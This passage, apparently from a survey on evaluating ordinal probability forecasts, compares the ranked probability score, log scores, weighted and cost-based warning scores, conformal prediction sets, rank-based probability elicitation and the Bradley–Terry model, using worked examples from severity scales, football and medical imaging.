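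The definition does not order every pair of forecasts. If a catastrophe occurs, A's totals of 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 are at least as high at every cut-point as the 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 of its rearranged version, so every distance-sensitive score ranks the rearranged version above A. But B's totals of 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80 are higher than A's at the two lowest cut-points and lower at the highest. Neither A nor B is more distant, so the RPS can rank A first and the cumulative log score can rank B first, although both are sensitive to distance.

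*Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* applies the idea to peer review by rewarding each reviewer for agreeing with the others. In one example, four reviewers grade a manuscript 0, 0, 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Under a rule that ignores the distance between grades, the two who gave 0 get 1 point each, and the others get nothing. Under the RPS, converted so that higher is better, the reviewers get 9.17, 9.17, 8.42 and 8.17, so the grade of 1 earns more than the grade of 4.

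The ordinary log score, by contrast, is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so it can't be sensitive to distance. With three or more categories, it is the only strictly proper local score, apart from rescaling and added constants. When a catastrophe occurs, splitting the minor level in two doesn't affect the score.

The case for locality is that only the probability a forecaster gave to what happened is evidence for or against that forecaster. When a catastrophe occurs, B's log score is better than A's by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, because B gave it four times the probability. Bayes' rule multiplies an observer's odds in favor of B over A by the same factor of four.

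*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) criticizes non-local scores because they can produce "unfortunate" evaluations. The CRPS, for example, favours outcomes near the middle of the forecast distribution, however little probability the forecaster put there, and so does the RPS. Suppose a forecaster expects an incident to be either contained at once or disastrous, and states (0.40, 0.10, 0.00, 0.10, 0.40). The RPS is 0.82 if the harm is substantial, which the forecaster had called impossible, and a worse 1.02 if it is negligible or catastrophic. The forecaster still has no reason to misreport, but a reader who assumes that a low score means the forecast anticipated the event would be wrong here. By contrast, *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) calls sensitivity to distance essential for grading such forecasts, and the disagreement has continued.

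### Scores measured against a baseline

According to *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (Forbes, 2013), the Brier and log scores implicitly reward forecasters relative to a uniform baseline. Under either rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is worst when the forecast is uniform and improves as the forecast moves away from uniform. The RPS has a stranger baseline. Its expected score for honest forecasters, Σ G_k(1 − G_k), is worst when every cumulative probability is one half, as in a forecast that gives a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe.

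Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, objected to the same feature in scores for yes/no questions, which treat a probability of one half as the hardest case. He proposed asymmetric rules that make scores more comparable between situations and applied one to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, combined a chosen baseline with sensitivity to distance. They extended two families of strictly proper scores, the power and pseudospherical families. For a yes/no question, Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, give the power score with a baseline as

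−[((r/q)^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1) − (r^γ/q^(γ−1) + (1 − r)^γ/(1 − q)^(γ−1) − 1)/γ].

Here r is the forecast probability of what happened, q is the baseline probability of it, and γ is a number above 1 that the evaluator chooses. The ordered version adds up such scores over the cut-points. As γ approaches 1, each term approaches −ln(r/q), and the total becomes the cumulative log score of the forecast minus that of the baseline. The pseudospherical family has the same limit. At γ = 2, the power score simplifies to a squared error:

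Σ [(F_k − 1[y ≤ k])² − (Q_k − 1[y ≤ k])²] / (2Q_k(1 − Q_k)),

where Q_k are the cumulative probabilities of the baseline. This is a weighted RPS minus the baseline's own weighted RPS, so a forecast that merely repeats the baseline scores 0 and a better one scores below 0. The weights grow as the baseline probabilities approach 0 or 1. With the past frequencies above as the baseline (totals of 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90), they are 2.4, 2.1, 3.1 and 5.6, so the cut-point below catastrophe counts most. A scores −0.39 if the harm is substantial and 0.17 if it is catastrophic. Merkle (2018), in *Proper Scoring Rules*, documents an R package with ordered versions of both families.

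| Score | A, substantial harm | A, catastrophe | B, substantial harm | B, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | 0.33 | 1.83 | 0.73 | 1.93 |
| Weighted RPS (1, 1.75, 3.5, 7) | 0.64 | 9.04 | 1.44 | 7.74 |
| Cumulative log score | 1.19 | 5.52 | 2.16 | 4.93 |
| Ordinary log score | 1.20 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Power score with baseline, γ = 2 | −0.39 | 0.17 | 0.60 | −0.51 |

Only the plain RPS prefers A after a catastrophe. The sizes of the numbers in different rows are not comparable.

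### Scores built from the costs of wrong warnings

Many forecasters, such as weather services that issue tiered warnings, have to publish a single level instead of a distribution. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology designed a score for this case. The warning service's designers choose the cut-points, a weight w_k for each, and a number α between 0 and 1 that sets the penalty for missed events relative to false alarms. For each cut-point between the warning and the outcome, the penalty is αw_k if the warning was too low and (1 − α)w_k if it was too high.

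Under this score, a forecaster should issue the highest warning level for which the probability of that level or worse exceeds 1 − α. With α = 0.9, this threshold is 10%. A forecaster who believes A warns of severe harm, because under A the probability of severe or worse harm is 20% and the probability of catastrophe is 5%. A forecaster who believes B warns of catastrophe. With weights of 1, 1.75, 3.5 and 7, if a catastrophe occurs, A's warning receives a penalty of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and B's receives none. If the harm is only substantial, the penalties are 0.35 for A's warning and 1.05 for B's. With α = 0.75, both forecasters warn of substantial harm and get the same score whatever happens. The score therefore gives forecasters an incentive to issue the right warning, but it can't distinguish between distributions that lead to the same warning.

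The costs determine both parameters. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss in a catastrophe. Compared with perfect foresight, a false alarm costs an extra $1 million and a miss an extra $49 million. Taggart and colleagues show that α is then one minus the cost-loss ratio, here 0.98, and the weight is the loss, here 50. The user should take the precaution when the probability exceeds 2%. A forecaster who states 0.5% when the true probability is 5% leads the user to skip the precaution, which raises the expected cost from $1 million to $2.5 million. Stating 54.5% instead of 50% costs the user nothing, because the user takes the precaution either way.

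When the users' costs are unknown, we again need to score the whole distribution. As in the earlier calculation with cost-loss ratios, averaging the warning penalty over evenly spread values of α gives half the weighted RPS. Averaging it with the log score's density over α instead gives the cumulative log score with the same weights. Choosing between the two scores therefore means guessing how the users' costs are distributed.

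A rainfall test shows how much depends on these penalties. Taggart and colleagues compared an automated system with the official forecast, which meteorologists adjust by hand, using two years of daily forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They set cut-points at 50 and 100 millimetres, weights of 1 and 4, and α = 0.75. The average penalties were nearly equal, and the difference was not statistically significant. But misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official forecast's. The automated system gave no warning on 37 of the 114 occasions of very heavy rain. The official forecast gave no warning on 13 of them, but it issued far more false alarms.

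Rescoring the same warnings with a different α breaks the tie. If misses and false alarms are equally bad (α = 0.5), the automated system's penalty is 39% lower. If misses are nine times as bad (α = 0.9), the official forecast's penalty is 26% lower. A farmer deciding whether to postpone harvesting and an emergency service deciding whether to put crews on standby could reasonably prefer different systems.

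Taggart and colleagues advise against using a different α for each level of a public warning service and suggest separate warning products where different values are essential. Their advice is awkward for a scale that runs from negligible harm to catastrophe, because precautions against its top level usually have a much lower cost-loss ratio than precautions against its mild levels. They also offer a variant of their score that penalizes near misses less, but it needs the measured quantity as well as its category, so it can't be used with levels defined only in words.

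### Fixing the score before the outcomes are known

Strict propriety does little to narrow the choice of score. Gneiting and Raftery prove that every bounded, strictly convex function of the forecast probabilities generates a strictly proper score, so there are infinitely many.

The choice of proper score can change which forecaster ranks first. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 yes/no questions about world events, and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between their Brier and log scores. One forecaster came third on the Brier score but last on the log score after a few extreme forecasts turned out wrong. In a group of 624 people, the average forecast beat 519 of them on the Brier score. It beat only 333 under another strictly proper rule, which emphasizes low probabilities, because it was good at predicting that nothing would change but scored very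 poorly when something did.

Merkle and Steyvers recommend first deciding how much weight to give false positives relative to false negatives. When false positives got between 0.2 and 0.8 of the total weight, the choice of scoring rule after that had little effect on their results. The choice mattered more outside that range, where decisions about precautions against catastrophes usually fall.

The weights also have to be public before anyone forecasts, because forecasters respond to them. Taggart and colleagues criticize several popular measures because forecasters don't know the penalty for an error when they issue a forecast. Their employer, for example, aimed to warn of at least 70% of fire-weather events while keeping false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. Late in the year, a forecaster with plenty of successful warnings but too many false alarms could best meet both targets by warning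 only when an event was nearly certain.

Weights that depend on the outcome are worse, because they make the score improper. Suppose an evaluator wants to emphasise catastrophes and multiplies the score by ten whenever one occurs. A forecaster who believes A would get the best expected score by stating a 34% chance of catastrophe instead of 5%. If the evaluator scored only the catastrophes, the best report would always be a 100% chance of catastrophe. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, warn that judging forecasts only on extreme events is bound to discredit skilful forecasters when events are hard to predict. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* recounts that a weighted likelihood score published in 2007 was improper for the same reason, and that the weighted CRPS was one of the replacements proposed in 2011. Weights on cut-points avoid the problem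 because they are the same whatever the outcome.

An evaluator with several kinds of users can announce several scores. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) argues that verification needs many complementary rules with well-understood properties. An evaluator who waits until after a catastrophe to choose the weight on the last cut-point can decide the winner, since A wins with a weight of 1 and B wins with a weight of 2.

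## Comparisons of the scores on simulated and real forecasts

Proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently, so researchers have looked for evidence that one score ranks them better than the others. The longest dispute concerns football (soccer), where a match ends in a home win, a draw or an away win. These results are ordered because a home team leading by one goal is one goal from a draw and two from defeat.

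### Five hypothetical matches

Constantinou and Fenton argued in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012) that a score for football forecasts has to respect the order of the outcomes. They found nine earlier studies that graded football forecasts with an explicit score, none of which used the RPS. To show why this mattered, they invented five matches with two forecasts each, α and β, and argued that α was better every time. Each forecast below lists the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, and each pair of scores lists α's first.

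| Match | Result | Forecast α | Forecast β | RPS | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home win | (1, 0, 0) | (0.90, 0.10, 0) | 0 / 0.010 | 0 / 0.020 | 0 / 0.105 |
| 2 | Home win | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.050 / 0.313 | 0.060 / 0.375 | 0.223 / 0.693 |
| 3 | Draw | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.245 / 0.370 | 0.735 / 0.860 | 1.204 / 1.204 |
| 4 | Home win | (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.60, 0.15, 0.25) | 0.183 / 0.223 | 0.245 / 0.245 | 0.511 / 0.511 |
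| 5 | Home win | (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.195 / 0.200 | 0.304 / 0.240 | 0.562 / 0.511 |

Only the RPS scores α better than β in all five matches. In match 3, Constantinou and Fenton prefer α because it favors neither team, and in match 4 because it puts more of the remaining 40% on the draw. They call match 5 the most controversial, since α gave the actual result less probability than β did. They defend choosing α with the example of a gambler who bets that the away team will not win. Forecast α gives that bet a 90% chance of winning, and β gives it 80%.

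Wheatcroft (2021), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, objected that one result cannot show which forecast was better. If the true probabilities in match 1 are β's, then β is the better forecast, even though α gets a perfect score nine times out of ten. In match 5, α would get a better RPS than β even if a home win were certain, because the RPS rewards the probability α put on a draw that could not happen. A small change to α also reverses the ranking. Moving three percentage points of its probability from the draw to the away win raises its RPS to 0.202, which is worse than β's.

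Wheatcroft recommends scoring the yes/no forecast separately for the gambler. This works for one person with one bet, but an evaluator who did the same for users at every cut-point and added up the scores would get the RPS.

### Wheatcroft's two simulations

Both simulations test how often a score identifies a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In the first, a coin toss decides whether α or β is the true distribution for a match, and the computer draws a result from that distribution. One forecaster always states the true distribution and the other always states the wrong one. After n matches, the score "selects" the forecaster with the better average. Wheatcroft reports that the log score outperformed the others, meaning that for the same n it more often selected the forecaster who knew the true distribution.

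He presents the results as graphs, but the design is simple enough that a normal approximation gives the number of matches each score needs to select the true forecaster about 95% of the time.

| Match | Log | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| 3 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 106 | 106 | 170 |
| 5 | 79 | 88 | 85 |

These figures agree with Wheatcroft's description. The log score is usually slightly ahead, and the RPS is far behind in match 4. Constantinou and Fenton designed that match to show the advantage of the RPS, since its two forecasts differ only in how they order the same probabilities. The RPS does badly there because of the home win, which happens 60% of the time. Both forecasters gave it 60%, so it is no evidence for either, yet it improves α's RPS by 0.04 relative to β's. This adds noise that averages out only over many matches.

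Match 1 needs separate treatment because α gives a home win probability 1. A single draw gives a forecaster who stated α an infinite log score, so that forecaster loses the comparison whatever happens in the other matches. Under the Brier score or the RPS, the forecaster can recover from one draw if the series is longer than 20 matches.

The second simulation uses more realistic probabilities, which Wheatcroft calculated from bookmakers' odds on matches in the top five English leagues since 2005. (The 2019 preprint gives the number of matches as 39,343, although the leagues in its appendix add up to 32,820.) For each simulated match, the computer picks one match's probabilities as the truth and draws a result. It then picks another match's probabilities as the imperfect forecast. The average difference per outcome between the two is limited to 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1. By this measure, the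 two forecasts in match 4 differ by 0.067.

At the two smallest limits, the log score did best, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS, and the gaps were widest in long series. At the two larger limits, the log score still did significantly better than the other two, which were about equal.

### Why the log score won

Lerch and colleagues gave an explanation before these experiments were run. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole series of results. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no test separates two fully specified hypotheses better than one based on this ratio. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) adds that the argument holds for any number of independent observations, however small.

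If one forecaster is exactly right, no other score can be expected to identify that forecaster more reliably than the log score. The simulations measured the size of this advantage, but their design had already determined that the log score would win. The one exception, in match 3 with three or fewer matches, probably comes from ties, because a draw there gives both forecasters the same log score.

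The log score's advantage can disappear when neither forecaster is right. Lerch and colleagues simulated 100 observations from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common. One forecaster stated a normal distribution, which makes such values very rare, and the other stated an equal mixture of the normal and true distributions. The mixture is the better forecast under every proper score, and the CRPS detected this more often than the log score did.

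Football researchers haven't settled on one score. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) uses the RPS as its main measure for 2,660 Italian matches because the results are ordered, and also reports the log and Brier scores. Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026), in *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, cite both sides of the dispute and report both the RPS and the log score. They tested forecasts at every minute of 280 English matches. Their best model had an RPS, divided by the number of cut-points, of 0.1325, compared with 0.1281 for prices on a betting exchange.

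### Medical images and the retained-samples test

Adrian Galdran's *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* uses real forecasts to argue for the RPS. The forecasts are the probabilities that a neural network gives to the possible grades of a medical image. One dataset has 17,270 images from 577 patients, graded for narrowing of the aortic valve as none, early or significant. The other has 88,702 photographs of retinas, sorted into five grades of diabetic eye disease.

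The network learned to minimise the log score. For each score, Galdran then ranked the network's forecasts on the test images and removed them step by step, starting with the worst. At each step he took the most probable grade as the network's answer for each remaining image. He compared these answers with the true grades using quadratic-weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that penalises errors by the square of their distance, and the expected cost of the errors. A score does well if removing the forecasts it rates worst improves these measures quickly. The table gives the area under the curve of each measure as forecasts are removed, so higher values are better for kappa and lower values are better for expected cost.

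| Sorted by | Heart: agreement | Heart: cost | Eye: agreement | Eye: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 13.46 | 3.76 | 17.36 | 2.84 |
| Log score | 13.56 | 3.62 | 17.44 | 2.67 |
| RPS | 14.76 | 2.68 | 17.81 | 1.99 |
| Squared absolute RPS | 14.95 | 2.53 | 17.86 | 1.88 |

The RPS clearly beats the Brier and log scores, but the test nearly guarantees this. It measures success by the distance between the predicted and true grades, and a distance-sensitive score removes the most distant errors first. An evaluator could probably do very well by ignoring the probabilities and removing the images whose predicted grade was furthest from the true one.

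Sorting this way is still useful for finding a model's most serious mistakes. On the retinal images, the forecast with the worst RPS put most of its probability on grade 5 when the true grade was 1. The forecast with the worst log score gave grade 2 the highest probability when the true grade was 1.

### The complaint about symmetry

The last row of the table is Galdran's own score, which he designed to correct what he calls a hidden preference for symmetric forecasts. When the middle of three levels occurs, the RPS divided by the number of cut-points is half the sum of the squared probabilities of the outer levels. For a given total probability on the outer levels, this is smallest when the two probabilities are equal. This RPS is 0.09 for (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) and 0.1025 for (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), so the first forecast does better although it gave the true level less probability.

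Constantinou and Fenton treated the same property as a strength when they preferred the symmetric forecast in match 3. It gives forecasters no reason to report a symmetric forecast they don't believe. Someone who believes (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) has an expected score of 0.1475 for reporting that belief and a worse one of 0.19 for reporting the symmetric forecast.

Some of the paper's other numbers don't follow from its formulas. It gives the forecasts (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.25, 0, 0.75) penalties of 1/8 and 1/4 when level 1 occurs, but the RPS formula gives 0.281 and 0.5625. The second penalty is twice the first either way, so the ranking doesn't change. The paper also states one forecast as (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), which adds up to 1.5, but uses the correct version, (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), in the calculation.

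### Why the squared absolute RPS is not proper

Galdran's score replaces the squared errors at the cut-points with absolute errors and squares their average:

squared absolute RPS = [Σ |F_k − 1[y ≤ k]| / (K − 1)]².

The paper's general formula divides by K − 1 outside the square, so with three levels the score could reach 2. Its worked example divides inside the square, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the symmetry example, the symmetric forecast gets 0.09 under the new score and the other gets 0.0625, as Galdran wanted.

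The sum inside the brackets equals E|X − y|, the forecast's average distance from the outcome. The plain RPS is proper because it subtracts half the forecast's own spread from this distance, and Galdran's score omits that subtraction. If a forecaster believes that three levels are equally likely, the honest report scores 0.25 when either outer level occurs and 0.111 when the middle one does, for an average of 0.204. The false report (0, 1, 0) scores 0.25 when either outer level occurs and 0 when the middle one does, for an average of 0.167. Lower scores are better, so the false report beats the honest one and Galdran's score is not proper.

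A forecast's average distance from the outcome is never smaller than the distance between its mean level and the outcome. The two are equal for every outcome only if the forecast puts all its probability on one level or on two neighbouring ones. A forecaster's best strategy is therefore to report only the levels on either side of their own mean, split so that the mean stays the same. A forecaster who believes A, the first of the two forecasts on the five-level severity scale, has a mean of 2.55 and should report 45% for minor harm and 55% for substantial harm. This lowers the expected score from 0.105 to 0.078. A forecaster who believes B should report 70% for minor harm and 30% for substantial harm, which hides a 20% chance of catastrophe.

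Galdran nevertheless lists the new score among the proper ones. The mistake may come from the paper's argument that the Brier score is proper because it is never negative and falls to zero when the forecast matches the outcome. The squared absolute RPS and the absolute penalty for yes/no forecasts also have both properties, but neither is proper.

In the retained-samples test, the improper score came first on both datasets and both measures, so that test can't show that a score is suitable for eliciting, comparing or training probability forecasts. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* lists the squared absolute RPS among its 82 metrics as a remedy for the RPS's faults. It states that the RPS is proper but does not discuss whether the new score is, so a reader choosing from the list could easily miss that the new score is improper.

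### Prediction sets built from the RPS

A newer use of the RPS doesn't grade forecasters at all. Conformal prediction is a method for turning any model's probabilities into a set of levels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, by Stefan Haas and colleagues, does this in three steps:

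1. Calculate the RPS of the model's forecasts on past cases whose true levels are known.
2. Find the cutoff that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new case, calculate the RPS the forecast would get if each level occurred, and keep the levels at or below the cutoff.

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the past ones. The set never has gaps, because the RPS falls until the median level and rises after it. Moving the outcome from level y to level y + 1 changes the RPS by 2F_y − 1, which is negative when the cumulative probability F_y is below one half and positive when it is above. With a cutoff of 1.0, the set for A is levels 1 to 4 and the set for B is levels 1 to 3.

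Other methods start from the most probable level and repeatedly add the more probable neighbour. For the forecast (0.09, 0.12, 0.40, 0.04, 0.35), their three-level set is levels 1 to 3, while the RPS gives levels 3 to 5. Haas and colleagues compare the sets by the expected distance from the true level to the nearest level in the set, which is 0.74 for levels 1 to 3 and 0.30 for levels 3 to 5.

They also present a theorem that, if the forecast is the true distribution, no gapless set of the smallest size with the required coverage has a lower expected distance than the set the RPS gives. The theorem fails for some distributions. For example, with (0.01, 0.14, 0.05, 0.70, 0.10) and a required coverage of 85%, the RPS gives levels 3 to 5, which have an expected distance of 0.16. Levels 2 to 4 form a set of the same size with higher coverage and an expected distance of 0.11.

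In experiments on medical images, photographs of faces and tabular data, the RPS sets tended to miss by less than those of rival methods, though one rival produced smaller sets. The main limitation for severity scales is that coverage is guaranteed only on average over all cases. If 5% of events are catastrophes, a method with 90% coverage could miss them all. The set for B leaves out catastrophe, to which B assigns a 20% probability.

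### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof that a score is proper covers every belief a forecaster might hold, and a single counterexample shows that a score is not proper. The RPS and the log score are both proper, so propriety alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

A simulation can compare how quickly two proper scores identify the better forecaster, but only in the situations it includes. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that questionable design choices can make any method look superior. Wheatcroft's design is reasonable, but it always includes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and he leaves comparisons between two imperfect forecasters to future work.

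The ranking of two imperfect forecasters depends on which errors a score penalizes more. For example, when the true chance of catastrophe is 5%, the binary log score penalizes a forecast of 0.5% about five times as heavily as one of 9.5%, while the squared error penalizes both equally. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that the log score has a similar tendency with numerical forecasts, favouring the less informative of two that are comparably wrong.

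Short test periods cause a different problem, which Lerch and colleagues found in simulations of weighted scores. If the sample contains no extreme event, the forecaster who gave extreme events the lower probability scores better. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 5%, there is a 36% chance that 20 events will include none. A forecaster who said 0.5% would then beat one who correctly said 5% at the last cut-point, and a larger weight there would increase the lead.

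A retained-samples test shows only that a score agrees with the measure of error chosen for the test. That is enough for deciding which of a model's mistakes to examine first.

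## Asking for rankings instead of probabilities

Every score described so far needs probabilities, but judging which of two things is more likely is often easier than putting a number on either. *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) recounts the argument that such comparisons are a sounder basis for elicitation than explicit numbers. Language models also have trouble with numbers, since their stated probabilities cluster on a few round values.

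A forecaster can rank the outcome levels of one question by how likely they are, which describes uncertainty about a single event. A forecaster can also rank several cases against one another, such as incidents by severity or answers by confidence.

### How little a ranking of levels determines

If a forecaster ranks the five levels from most to least likely and puts catastrophe last, the forecaster's probability of catastrophe could be anything from 0 to 20%. It cannot be higher, because the other four levels are at least as likely and the total is 100%.

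| Rank | Possible probability | Rank-order centroid | Fixed ratio of 0.716 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most likely) | 20% to 100% | 0.457 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0 to 50% | 0.257 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0 to 33% | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0 to 25% | 0.090 | 0.128 |
| 5 (least likely) | 0 to 20% | 0.040 | 0.092 |

The third column shows the best-known rule for turning a ranking into probabilities. The rank-order centroid gives the level in position j of K the probability

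p_j = (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/K) / K.

Every distribution that fits the ranking is a mixture of five extreme ones: all the probability on the top-ranked level, one half on each of the top two, one third on each of the top three, and so on, up to one fifth on each of the five. The rule takes the plain average of these five distributions. Only the fifth gives the lowest-ranked level any probability, so that level's average is 0.20/5 = 0.04.

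This average is the best guess if every distribution that fits the ranking is equally plausible. That assumption is poor for rare harms because it implies only a 2% chance that the last-ranked level has a probability below one in a thousand, whether the question is about a chemical plant or a kitchen.

The rule works well for forecast A, whose probabilities are spread out. Converting A's ranking into centroids and splitting the tie between minor and substantial harm evenly gives (0.157, 0.357, 0.357, 0.090, 0.040). If A is the true distribution, reporting these centroids instead of A raises the expected RPS only from 0.6175 to 0.625. The rule does much worse for a forecaster who correctly believes (0.97, 0.02, 0.007, 0.002, 0.001). The centroids turn a 0.1% chance of catastrophe into 4% and raise the expected RPS from 0.043 to 0.40.

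The rule comes from decision analysis, where people rank attributes, such as the price and safety of a car, and a formula turns the ranks into weights. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* compared three such formulas and found the centroid the most accurate. But *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight methods with a large sample of weights that people had stated, and the sum reciprocal method came closest on average. A fixed ratio, with each weight 0.716 times the one above it, did equally well on three of the measures. For five levels, that ratio gives the last level 9.2%, more than twice the centroid's 4%. These results may also not carry over to probabilities, because people probably don't list attributes that matter a thousand times less than the others, while one outcome can be a thousand times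 less likely than another.

Numbers can be useful even when they contain errors. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated people with unbiased but noisy judgments and found that numerical ratios beat rankings at some levels of error.

### When an ordering fits some set of probabilities

A forecaster can also compare combinations of levels, for example by judging that "severe or catastrophic" is less likely than "minor". Five levels have 32 combinations, including the empty one and the full scale. The theory of comparative probability studies such orderings, and its main question is when an ordering fits some set of numerical probabilities. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* uses the statistician Leonard Savage's definition of a full fit, in which one event ranks at least as high as another exactly when its probability is at least as high.

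Bruno de Finetti proposed five axioms for such orderings. The certain event must rank above the impossible one, and nothing may rank below the impossible one. The ordering must be transitive and must compare every pair of events. Adding the same event to both sides must not change a comparison, provided the added event cannot occur together with either of the original two. For example, if catastrophic harm is less likely than severe harm, then "minor or catastrophic" must be less likely than "minor or severe".

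According to Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, de Finetti conjectured in 1949 that conditions like these were sufficient. He was replying to a friend, the mathematician George Polya, who held that numbers should play little role in modelling belief. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture with an example that needs just five basic outcomes. On the severity scale, their ordering could include these judgments:

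- Substantial harm is more likely than severe or catastrophic harm.
- Minor or severe harm is more likely than substantial or catastrophic harm.
- Negligible or catastrophic harm is more likely than substantial or severe harm.
- Substantial, severe or catastrophic harm is more likely than negligible or minor harm.

The left sides of the first three judgments contain every level once, so their probabilities add up to 1. The right sides contain each of the three worst levels twice. The chance of substantial or worse harm must therefore be below one half, but the fourth judgment puts it above one half. No probabilities fit all four judgments, although the full ordering satisfies all of de Finetti's axioms.

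Dana Scott's 1964 theorem gives the missing condition. A forecaster must not hold a list of comparisons, at least one of them strict, in which every level appears equally often on the favoured and the rejected side. Snow explains this with $1 bets. Suppose the forecaster bets on the favoured side of each judgment above and gets $1 for each bet that comes true. Together these bets pay $2 after a catastrophe and $1 after minor harm, and so would bets on the rejected sides. The two sets of bets pay the same whatever happens, so the forecaster can't reasonably prefer one set to the other.

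Even an ordering that meets Scott's condition can leave the probability of a rare outcome undetermined. A forecaster who assigns five levels, from best to worst, probabilities of (0.97, 0.02, 0.007, 0.002, 0.001) ranks all 32 combinations of levels in the same order as one who assigns (16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31, 1/31), because in both forecasts each level is more likely than all the worse ones together. But the first forecaster gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, while the second gives it 3.2%, about 32 times as much.

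Comparisons with events of known probability remove the ambiguity. Savage suggested using imaginary coin tosses for this. The first forecaster judges a catastrophe to be less likely than nine heads in a row (0.20%) and slightly more likely than ten (0.098%), while the second judges it to be more likely than five heads in a row (3.1%). Snow doubts that coin tosses would have appealed to de Finetti, who wanted a purely subjective foundation, but they work well for an evaluator who only needs the number.

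A forecaster can rationally rank the five levels while declining to compare combinations of them. Konek describes a weaker standard under which an incomplete ordering fits a set of probability distributions, and some philosophers think that sparse evidence calls for incomplete opinions. The centroid rule replaces that set with its average, which adds information the forecaster never gave.

### Paying for truthful rankings

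An evaluator can reward an honest ranking of the levels by setting the penalty equal to the rank the forecaster gave the level that occurred. A forecaster who believes A expects a penalty of 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.35. Swapping severe and catastrophic harm raises this to 2.45. Ranking a less likely level directly ahead of a more likely one raises the expected penalty by the difference between their probabilities, so an honest ranking minimizes it.

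For some questions, no payment rule makes honesty the best strategy for every forecaster. Suppose the evaluator asks whether the forecaster is more than 60% sure of some level of harm, without asking which. Someone certain of negligible harm should answer yes, and so should someone certain of catastrophe, but someone who gives each a 50% chance should answer no. For either answer, the third person's expected payment is the average of what the first two would expect. So if "yes" pays better for both of them, it also pays better for the third, who then has a reason to lie.

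Lambert and Shoham (2009) found the exact conditions under which payments can make people answer multiple-choice questions truthfully, and looked closely at questions whose answers have an order. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, explain the condition geometrically. Each possible answer covers a region of beliefs, and truthful payments exist only if these regions form a power diagram, a division of space in which each region contains the points closest to its own centre after the squared distance to each centre is adjusted by a constant for that centre. This is because the expected payment for each answer is a linear function of the probabilities, and the best answer is the one with the highest expected payment. Borgwardt and Frongillo also give a linear program that tests whether a set of regions forms a power diagram.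 A paper presented at Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop* notes that this condition is stricter than requiring each region to be convex, and convexity is the requirement that the 60% question fails.

Payments also need something to check the answers against. An evaluator who asks which of two answers is more likely to be right can pay $1 if the chosen one is right, but nobody directly observes the "true severity" of an incident. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) studies payments tied to trusted data from an independent source, and shows that data preferred for estimation are also preferred for elicitation, but not the other way round.

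### The Bradley–Terry model

To rank many cases, an evaluator usually asks for comparisons two at a time and combines them. The standard method, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each case i a positive score s_i and assumes that

P(i wins against j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

Suppose judges compare three incidents by severity. They call X worse than Y in 75% of comparisons, and Y worse than Z in 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, X's score is then three times Y's and Y's is four times Z's, so the scores could be 12, 4 and 1. The model predicts that judges will call X worse than Z in 12/13, or 92%, of comparisons. Real comparisons rarely fit any set of scores exactly, so fitting the model means choosing the scores that make all the observed choices most probable. Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same curve on a logarithmic scale but are updated after each comparison.

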